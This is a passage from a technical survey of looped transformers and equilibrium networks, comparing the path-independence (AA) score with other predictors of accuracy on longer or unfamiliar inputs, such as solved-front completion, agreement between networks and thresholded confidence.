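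Logan used this variation to save computation. The stopping rule calculates each token's KL divergence after every loop and keeps the token's current output once the divergence falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, a token whose divergences were 0.2, 0.01 and 0.0004 at loops two, three and four would stop after loop four. The rule matched the prediction quality of running eight loops for every token while using an average of 4.94, or 38% fewer.

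A small trained predictor of when to stop needed 7.99 loops to reach the same quality. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) also found that simple stopping rules based on the model's confidence often matched or beat learned ones in other models.

Logan reports a reduction in loops, but the test ran no faster because the code still put every token through all the loops and ignored the output of the extra ones. The result also comes from a single training run.

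Neither a low residual nor a stable output shows that the answer is right or that other starting points would lead to it. Logan evaluated the model starting from both noise and zeros. The average losses differed by only 0.013, but the two evaluations used different numbers of text passages, and Logan didn't compare the results token by token.

### Running past the training depth

In Logan's model, the average loss fell from 3.80 after one loop to 3.20 after eight and was still 3.20 after 32. This is only a weak test of the Path Independence Hypothesis, because the test passages were ordinary web text rather than problems harder than those in training.

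Other looped models get worse when they run for more loops than they were trained with. In *Simply Stabilizing Looped Transformers via Fully Looped Architecture*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) passed the result of each loop to every layer in the next one, which kept training stable with up to 12 loops. They trained each model with a fixed number of loops, and every model did best at exactly that number. The model trained with nine loops did much worse with 12, so stable training doesn't guarantee good results in longer runs.

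Ouro's accuracy declines more slowly as loops are added. In *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) tested its 2.6-billion-parameter version on logic circuits with two possible answers. Accuracy fell from 64.2% at four loops, the number used in training, to 58.3% at 32. The "agreement" in the title is between the loop used in training and the loop used afterwards, not between runs from different starting states.

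Removing the normalisation that Ouro applies between loops reduced accuracy to zero by the fourth loop, although the state never grew to much more than twice its original length. Checking for growth in the state can reveal divergence, but it would not have detected this failure.

| Model | Starting state | Loops in training | Does the state settle? | Effect of running past the training depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
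| Huginn | Noise | Random, 32 on average | Yes, for nearly all tokens | Same or better |
| Logan's model | Noise | Random, about 8 | Yes, for nearly all tokens | Same |
| Ouro | The encoded text | 4 | No | Worse |
| Fully Looped Transformer | The encoded text | Fixed for each model | Not measured | Worse |

The models that settle are the ones that tolerate extra loops, as the hypothesis predicts. But these models were also trained with random starts and a random number of loops, so we can't tell from the table which feature matters. In Logan's smaller experiments, a model always trained with four loops had a loss of 1.97 at four loops and 2.50 at 16, while one trained with a random number of loops stayed at about 1.88.

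Blayney and colleagues isolated the effect of stability more directly by training small versions of Parcae that multiply the old state by a fixed number ρ when carrying it into the next loop. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, and predictions got worse when the model ran more loops than in training. In the stable versions, which used lower values of ρ, predictions stayed about equally good. This is better evidence that stability keeps predictions from getting worse in longer runs, but they did not compare runs from different starting states.

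### Why language models are harder to test

A maze network gives one answer per maze, but a language model has a separate state for each token. Averaging over tokens can hide a difference between end states at the token that decides the answer, just as one wrong bit barely changes the score of a long prefix-sum string. A tester should therefore score the decisive tokens separately. Starting one question from another's end state is also difficult, because the end state of a 60-token question doesn't fit a 90-token one, but pairing questions of equal length would solve this.

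Text also has many acceptable continuations. One run might begin its answer with "She" and another with "The", and both might go on to give the right number. If these two words have probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, a tiny difference between end states can change which one the model outputs. After that, the two runs have different inputs, so comparing their states no longer tests path independence. A tester can avoid this by giving both runs the same fixed text and comparing their states and predictions at each token. To judge correctness, the tester can let each run generate text freely and compare only the final answers, always selecting the most likely token so that random sampling doesn't add differences.

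The third difficulty comes from attention. As a transformer generates text, it stores vectors called keys and values for each token and uses them to process later tokens. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), standard implementations store a separate set for each layer and each loop. If a tester restarts only the newest token, the stored vectors still come from the original run and may pull the new run towards the old end state. The two runs could then reach the same end state even if restarting the whole text would have led to a different one.

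Stored vectors also complicate the definition of the learned step. At each loop, a new token uses the vectors that earlier tokens produced at that same loop, so the step applied to the new token keeps changing until the earlier tokens' vectors stop changing between loops. If a stopping rule ends an earlier token's run after four loops, that token has no vectors for the fifth, and the model needs a substitute. Logan did not test this during text generation.

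Huginn may not be very sensitive to such substitutions. Geiping and colleagues found no significant change in its score on a conversation benchmark when they compressed the stored vectors, but with standard errors of about 0.4 points, they could have missed a moderate effect. A clean test of path independence would avoid the problem by giving every token a new starting state and recomputing all the stored vectors, so each restart would take as much computation as processing the whole text again.

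## Comparison with other predictors of accuracy

The AA score is one of several ways to predict how well a network will do on harder inputs. In the most direct comparison so far, Zhang and colleagues trained three sets of looped transformers and tested which measurements on short sequences identified the networks that did best on long ones. The AA score was not the best predictor in any set.

### Three sets of sixteen networks

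Each set contained 16 networks that differed only in their random seed. In all three tasks, the input is a sequence of elements g₁, …, gₙ, and the output at position i is the product of the first i elements. In the S4 task, the elements are the 24 ways to rearrange four objects, and the product of two rearrangements is the result of doing both in turn. In the A5 task, the elements are the 60 rearrangements of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps. The third task is parity, the prefix-sum task from earlier sections.

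The networks trained on sequences of up to 32 elements. The A5 and parity networks ran one loop per element, or 32 for the longest sequences. The S4 networks ran only ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 3 loops for n elements, or eight for 32 elements. Zhang and colleagues measured every predictor on sequences of up to 32 elements and compared it with the share of correct positions on longer sequences. Their main text gives the test lengths as 64 and 128, but their appendix lists 32 and 64.

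They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a network's rank on the predictor and its rank on accuracy. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. If four networks rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on the predictor and 1, 2, 4, 3 on accuracy, then Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.8.

| Measurement at lengths up to 32 | S4 | A5 | Parity |
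|---|---|---|---|
| AA score | +0.31 | −0.66 | +0.21 |
| Completion within the training budget | +0.83 | +0.90 | +0.58 |
| Speed of the solved front | +0.87 | not defined | +0.38 |
| Similarity of successive states | −0.02 | −0.77 | +0.01 |
| Similarity of successive Jacobians | −0.61 | −0.79 | +0.11 |

With 16 networks, two unrelated rankings have a correlation beyond ±0.5 about one time in twenty. The AA results for S4 and parity are therefore compatible with no relationship, while the A5 result suggests a real relationship in the wrong direction. Completion was also good at separating the more accurate half of each set from the rest, with AUROCs of 0.94, 1.00 and 0.84, all well above those given earlier for the AA score.

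### Convergence time and the solved front

Completion and speed describe how a network reaches its answer. Zhang and colleagues decode the state after every loop and define a position's convergence time as the first loop after which its decoded output no longer changes. They calculate it only for inputs the network solves.

A small example is the earlier prefix-sum rule, in which each bit becomes the previous output bit plus the current input bit. For the input 1011, starting from zeros, the outputs are as follows.

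| Loop | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | **1** | **1** | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | **1** | **1** | **0** | 0 |
| 4 | **1** | **1** | **0** | **1** |

Bold marks outputs that have reached their final value. The convergence times are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the front of solved positions advances by one position per loop. With only three loops, the front would stop at position 3 and completion would be 75%.

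The trained networks worked in a similar way, and their speed depended on the training budget. Across 23 networks, the front of solved positions moved at almost exactly the speed needed to finish in time. Networks with one loop per element solved one position per loop, and networks with half as many loops solved two per loop. The S4 networks in the comparison needed to solve four positions per loop on their longest training sequences but typically solved only about two.

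This suggests a simple way to choose the number of loops. If the front moves v positions per loop on short sequences, a sequence of n elements needs about n/v loops. For an S4 network on 48 elements, this rule gave nearly the same accuracy as choosing the best number of loops in hindsight.

### Why end states can look alike

Once a run has reached a fixed point, skipping an iteration does not change the answer, and successive states and Jacobians are identical. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nothing about the earlier computation can be learned from measurements near the end of a settled run. They tested this on the 64 small networks mentioned earlier, which solved anywhere from none to all of the sequences longer than those in training. Fifty solved enough slightly longer inputs for a skipping test, and all fifty kept every correct answer when they skipped a single iteration.

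This argument does not fully apply to the AA score, which can still detect runs that settle in different places. The score is uninformative when all the networks being compared are close to path independent, because their scores are all near 1 and tiny differences determine the ranking. Suppose one network solves one position per loop and another solves two. After a long run, both have an AA score of 1. But with only 16 loops for a sequence of 32 elements, the faster network solves the whole sequence and the slower one solves half.

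### How far the comparison tests the hypothesis

Completion had some advantages in this comparison. Unlike the AA score, it requires the correct answers for the short sequences. It is also closely related to ordinary accuracy on those sequences, but Zhang and colleagues did not include ordinary accuracy in the comparison. In the A5 task, only about a third of the networks they trained from scratch learned to multiply long sequences, and the others never got past the second position. A perfect AUROC for completion may therefore show little more than that networks that fail at 32 elements also fail at 64.

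Those failed A5 networks also fall outside the Path Independence Hypothesis, which covers only networks that fit their training data. They may explain the negative correlation. A network that fails to learn the task can settle quickly on the same useless state from every start and get a high AA score. A successful network needs nearly all its loops to finish, so if the score used the training number of loops, its runs from borrowed starts may have stopped before settling, lowering its score.

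The S4 comparison has a different problem. The hypothesis concerns networks that receive many more iterations than in training, but at 128 elements the S4 networks had only ten loops. In ten loops, a front moving at two positions per loop can solve only about 20 positions, so faster networks almost automatically got more positions right.

Parity is the fairest of the three tests because the number of loops grew with input length and networks like these usually fit their training data. Completion still did better than the AA score on parity (+0.58 versus +0.21), but the two values are not clearly different with only 16 networks.

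### Reconciling this with the 2022 results

Anil and colleagues found a strong correlation between AA scores and accuracy on prefix sums. Their study differed from this one in at least four ways that could matter.

| | Anil and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths used for the AA score | 16 to 256 | up to 32 |
| Iterations when measuring accuracy | 512 | training schedule, extended to the new length |
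| Differences between networks | learning rate, depth, solver and other settings | random seed only |
| Architecture | convolutional | transformer |

The input lengths used to compute the score are probably one important cause. Low scores in the 2022 networks mostly came from divergence, and a network that diverges at 256 bits may settle at 32, so a score computed only at 32 bits would miss the problem. In that case, the score detects failures on the inputs used to compute it, but a score from easier inputs does not predict failures on harder ones.

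The choice of networks is probably another factor. Poor training settings can lower both the score and accuracy, but networks that differ only in their seed share the same settings, so there are fewer differences for the score to detect.

The architecture may matter because convolutional filters only pass information between neighbouring positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this makes the front move steadily and keeps distant positions from interfering with it. With attention, every position can affect every other, and longer sequences can produce new kinds of failure. On the standard prefix-sum data, their best transformers solved no strings of 256 bits, while convolutional networks had solved strings of 512 bits.

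Their transformers also differed in whether they repaired damaged states. Zhang and colleagues took the solved part of a run on one input and inserted it into a run on another at loop 16. An A5 network replaced 99% of the inserted answers with answers for its own input, but an S4 network kept at least 97% of them. An S5 network, trained on all 120 rearrangements of five objects, also failed to repair values it had already stored. If such damage is permanent, the S4 and S5 networks are path dependent. Yet all ten S5 networks trained the same way solved at least 92% of sequences twice as long as those in training. A network can therefore solve harder problems from its usual starting state even if it cannot recover from a damaged one.

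An experiment could settle the question by varying these factors separately. It would train convolutional networks and transformers on prefix sums, with several learning rates and at least 30 seeds for each, and keep only the networks that solve the training lengths. For each network, it would calculate AA scores at 32 and 128 bits, once with the number of loops used in training and once with 512, and then compare the scores with accuracy on separate 128-bit strings after 512 loops.

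If only the scores from 128 bits predicted accuracy among networks with the same settings, the difference in lengths would explain the conflict. If the scores predicted accuracy only when networks with different learning rates were pooled, the scores would mainly be detecting poor training settings. A correlation in the convolutional networks but not in the transformers would suggest that the architecture explains the conflict. The experiment is practical because the smallest of these transformers take minutes to train.

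### Changing the starting state of a language model

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of disturbance to eight larger models in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, adding random noise to each model's starting state. Three, including Huginn, have input injection and normally start from noise. The other five, including four versions of Ouro, start from the encoded prompt and receive it only once.

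The models with input injection were hardly affected on average, even when the noise was 50 times as large as the starting state. They refused requests and produced broken text about as often as before. The other five models collapsed when the noise was four times as large. Some wrote fluent text about unrelated topics. The noise had destroyed their only copy of the prompt, so this result is weak evidence about path independence.

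Stable averages can hide changes in individual answers. At the two highest noise levels, Huginn's refusal rate stayed at 7%, but it lost 14 of the 90 refusals it had given without noise and gained 15 new ones among 1,260 other answers. At the highest noise level, the three models' answers shared only 39% to 77% of their words with the originals. Olszowiec and colleagues disturbed only the last token of each prompt, so the undisturbed tokens may have helped the models recover. They also did not check whether answers that survived the noise were more often correct.

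### Changing the input

*How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) notes that in experiments, equilibrium models did not resist small changes to their inputs. Researchers had expected them to, because a fixed point attracts nearby states. That attraction pulls the state back to the fixed point for the current input, but changing the input can move the fixed point itself, and the network will settle just as firmly on the new one.

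Suppose a network classifies 32-by-32-pixel colour images, each made up of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Its state is a single number z, and each step replaces z with (z + w·x)/2, where x is the image and every weight in w is 1 or −1. The state converges to w·x from every starting value, so the network is path independent on every image. It outputs "cat" if the end state is positive and "dog" if it is negative.

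An attacker can change every number in the image by 8/255, about 3% of the range, raising it where the weight is 1 and lowering it where the weight is −1. A person would barely notice, but the end state rises by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. If end states are usually between −50 and 50, this changes the label of every "dog" image in that range to "cat". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the end state by less than 2. The AA score is 1 before and after the attack.

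Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, found the same weakness in a real equilibrium model. The model classified 92.53% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0% when an attack changed each colour value by up to 8/255, using ten small steps that followed the gradient to increase the model's loss.

Training on attacked images helped equilibrium models about as much as it helps ordinary networks. Under the strongest attack tested on each, an equilibrium model with 10 million parameters was 47.1% accurate and an ordinary network of the same size was 48.5% accurate. With 48 million parameters, the figures were 51.7% and 52.2%. Reaching a fixed point therefore gave the models no clear advantage. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023)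 later got better results by also controlling the states that the model passes through on its way to the fixed point.

An attack can also make a model look more robust than it is. Yang, Pang and Liu trained one model whose solver did not converge within its limit of eight iterations. An attack that used the exact gradient formula for fixed points left the model 80% accurate, slightly better than with no attack. The formula gave the wrong gradient because the model had not reached a fixed point. An attack with a different gradient estimate reduced accuracy to 37%, and one that used no gradients reduced it to 6%. Testers who search for bad starting states face a similar problem when the gradient vanishes, as an earlier section explained.

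Attacks are a poor way to check individual answers. The attack on the ordinary equilibrium model changed every right answer into a wrong one, so a check based on it would have flagged every right answer. Milder changes are more useful. Neighbourhood invariance slightly alters an input in several ways and measures how often the predicted label stays the same. Each altered copy requires one complete run, about as much computation as a restart.

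Tests that alter the input are difficult to use on algorithmic problems, where a small change can also change the right answer. Removing one wall from a maze, for example, can create a shorter route. A tester would need changes with a known effect on the answer, such as rotating the maze or relabelling the digits of a Sudoku puzzle.

### Comparing separately trained networks

Another method compares networks with different parameters. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured how often pairs of networks gave the same label, both on data like their training data and on unfamiliar data. When they plotted the two agreement rates against each other on a probit scale, the points often fell close to a straight line. On the same datasets, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data also formed a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A tester can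 draw the agreement line without labels for the unfamiliar data and use it in place of the accuracy line.

For photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line was

y = 0.870x − 0.239,

where x and y are the probit values of agreement on clear and foggy images. Take a network that is 95% accurate on clear images. The probit value of 95% is 1.645, so the line gives 1.192, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 88.3% in fog. The true accuracy line, y = 0.834x − 0.228, gives 87.4%.

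A refined version of this method was typically off by 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points on eight datasets where the plotted points formed a line. Treating the agreement rate as the accuracy was less reliable, with average errors of up to 9 percentage points. On two other datasets, tissue samples from new hospitals and wildlife photographs from new locations, the plotted points did not form a line and the refined method was off by about 5 percentage points. A tester can see without labels that the points don't form a line, which is a warning that the estimate may be less accurate.

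The method needs at least three networks, and training them can take far more computation than running one from several starting points. Baek and colleagues also tried networks saved at different stages of a single training run, which gave average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two datasets. A developer who keeps these saved versions may therefore not need to train any other networks.

Its main weakness is that different networks can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of language models and found that when both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models that guessed at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, and so did models from the same company.

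Comparing separately trained networks may reveal some errors that restarting one network cannot, because every restart uses the same parameters and therefore the same learned rule. But the comparison only helps if the networks have learned different rules. DT-Net and PI-Net, for example, did almost equally badly on mazes with loops, which neither had seen in training.

### Confidence and other measures without disturbance

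The least demanding measures use only the network's ordinary run. One is confidence, the probability the network assigns to its chosen answer. Average confidence often overstates accuracy on unfamiliar data, so average thresholded confidence sets a threshold using familiar data with known answers. If a network gets 900 of 1,000 familiar inputs right, the method sets the threshold so that confidence is above it for 900 of the 1,000. If confidence is above it for 700 of 1,000 new inputs, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

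The error of such a method can depend heavily on its details. For one set of artificially altered heart images, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports an average error of 15.1 points for an estimate from raw confidence and 3.2 points for the threshold method. Replacing the probability with energy, another confidence score, raised the error of the raw estimate to 62.3 points.

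The residual, which earlier sections covered, also needs no disturbance and only one more iteration.

### Tests on unfamiliar data

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained networks and 29 unfamiliar datasets. For each dataset, it measured how closely each method's ranking of the networks matched their ranking by true accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for three of the methods on seven of the datasets.

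| Unfamiliar data | Thresholded confidence | Same label after altering the input | Agreement between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially corrupted photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Objects from unusual angles (ObjectNet) | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Photographs that fooled an earlier network (ImageNet-A) | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Wildlife cameras in new locations (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
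| Tissue samples from another hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 |
| Blond men, in a test of recognising blond hair (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| A patient subgroup in chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 |

All three methods worked well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had mostly used, but none worked on every dataset. They did especially badly on subgroups that break a pattern in the training data. In the hair-colour dataset, most blond people in the training images were women, and Yu and colleagues suggest that the networks therefore label blond men as not blond with high confidence. Networks that learn the same false pattern also agree with one another, and slightly altering the image doesn't remove the pattern. The methods did not fail in this way when the tests divided images by the type of object shown, which involved no such pattern.

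Changes in how common each kind of input is can also make these methods unreliable. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) used several measures to rank networks that classify white blood cells. One was how evenly a network spread its predictions across cell types. When every type was equally common, this measure had a rank correlation of +0.89 with true performance, compared with +0.88 for agreement between networks and +0.27 for accuracy on the original data. But the measure of spread failed consistently when some types became much more common than others. This is to be expected, because even a perfect network will give one label 90% of the time if 90% of cells are of that type. The study did not test agreement between networks under these conditions.

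Many of these methods also assume that inputs are independent. This isn't true of graphs, where a network uses the features of neighbouring nodes. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) found that its label-free estimate of accuracy was too high on two graphs.

None of these tests included the AA score, and most of the networks tested do not repeat a learned step, so the tests leave open whether the AA score would have done better or worse. They do show that success on one kind of unfamiliar data, such as longer bit strings, is weak evidence of success on another.

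### Running for longer

For a network that repeats a step, a tester can also let the run continue and check whether the answer changes. Doubling the number of iterations takes about as much computation as one restart.

In Zhang and colleagues' S4 networks, accuracy rose with extra loops and then fell. On sequences of 32 elements, it averaged 69% after 8 loops, 97% after 16 and 78% after 48. The drop means that the decoded answer changed at at least 19% of positions between loops 16 and 48. A tester could have noticed these changes without knowing the right answers, but would not have known whether to trust the answers from loop 16 or loop 48.

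Olszowiec and colleagues similarly tracked each token's prediction in eight language models. In six of them, between 76% and 89% of the tokens in an answer had their final prediction after the first iteration. In Huginn, 33% did, and the share reached 90% only after 8 to 11 of its 16 iterations.

Another test measured how well each iteration predicted the next token of mathematics prompts, where the right token is known. Huginn's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 62.0%, with almost all of the gain made by the tenth iteration. The smaller Ouro model was trained with four iterations, and running two more lowered its accuracy from 60.5% to 58.0%. Its confidence also became less reliable. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 8.7 points at the last iteration, compared with 5.7 at its best.

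Across the models, 3% to 11% of prompt tokens were predicted correctly at some iteration but incorrectly at the end. A majority vote across iterations was never better than the best single iteration. Each iteration starts from the state the previous one produced, so the iterations are not independent attempts.

A stable answer can still be wrong. The 239 stationary Sudoku failures from an earlier section, for example, would all have passed this test.

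### The measures side by side

The table lists what each measure changes, what it takes to compute, the best evidence for it on unfamiliar data, and its most common failure.

| Measure | What changes | Cost | Best evidence on unfamiliar data | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA score | Starting state | One full run per restart, plus the original | Strong correlation across training settings (Anil and colleagues), but weak or negative across seeds (Zhang and colleagues) | Every start leads to the same wrong answer |
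| Invariance to altered inputs | Input | One full run per altered copy | Rank correlation of 0.82 on corrupted photographs, −0.79 on an X-ray subgroup (Yu and colleagues) | The alteration leaves a misleading pattern in place, or changes the right answer |
| Agreement between networks | Parameters | At least three networks, or saved versions of one | Average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 points on eight datasets (Baek and colleagues) | Networks share the same mistakes |
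| Stability under extra iterations | Depth | Additional iterations of one run | Reveals that answers change in networks that lose accuracy in long runs (Zhang and colleagues) | The run has settled on a wrong answer |
| Thresholded confidence | Nothing | One run, plus familiar data with known answers | Rank correlation of 0.95 on corrupted photographs, 0.05 on an X-ray subgroup (Yu and colleagues) | The network is confident but wrong |
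| Residual | Nothing | One additional iteration | Identifies unfinished runs on hard Sudoku puzzles | The run has settled on a wrong answer |
| Completion of the solved front | Nothing | Decoding after every loop, plus short problems with known answers | Rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.90 across seeds (Zhang and colleagues) | The learned rule works on short problems but not on long ones |
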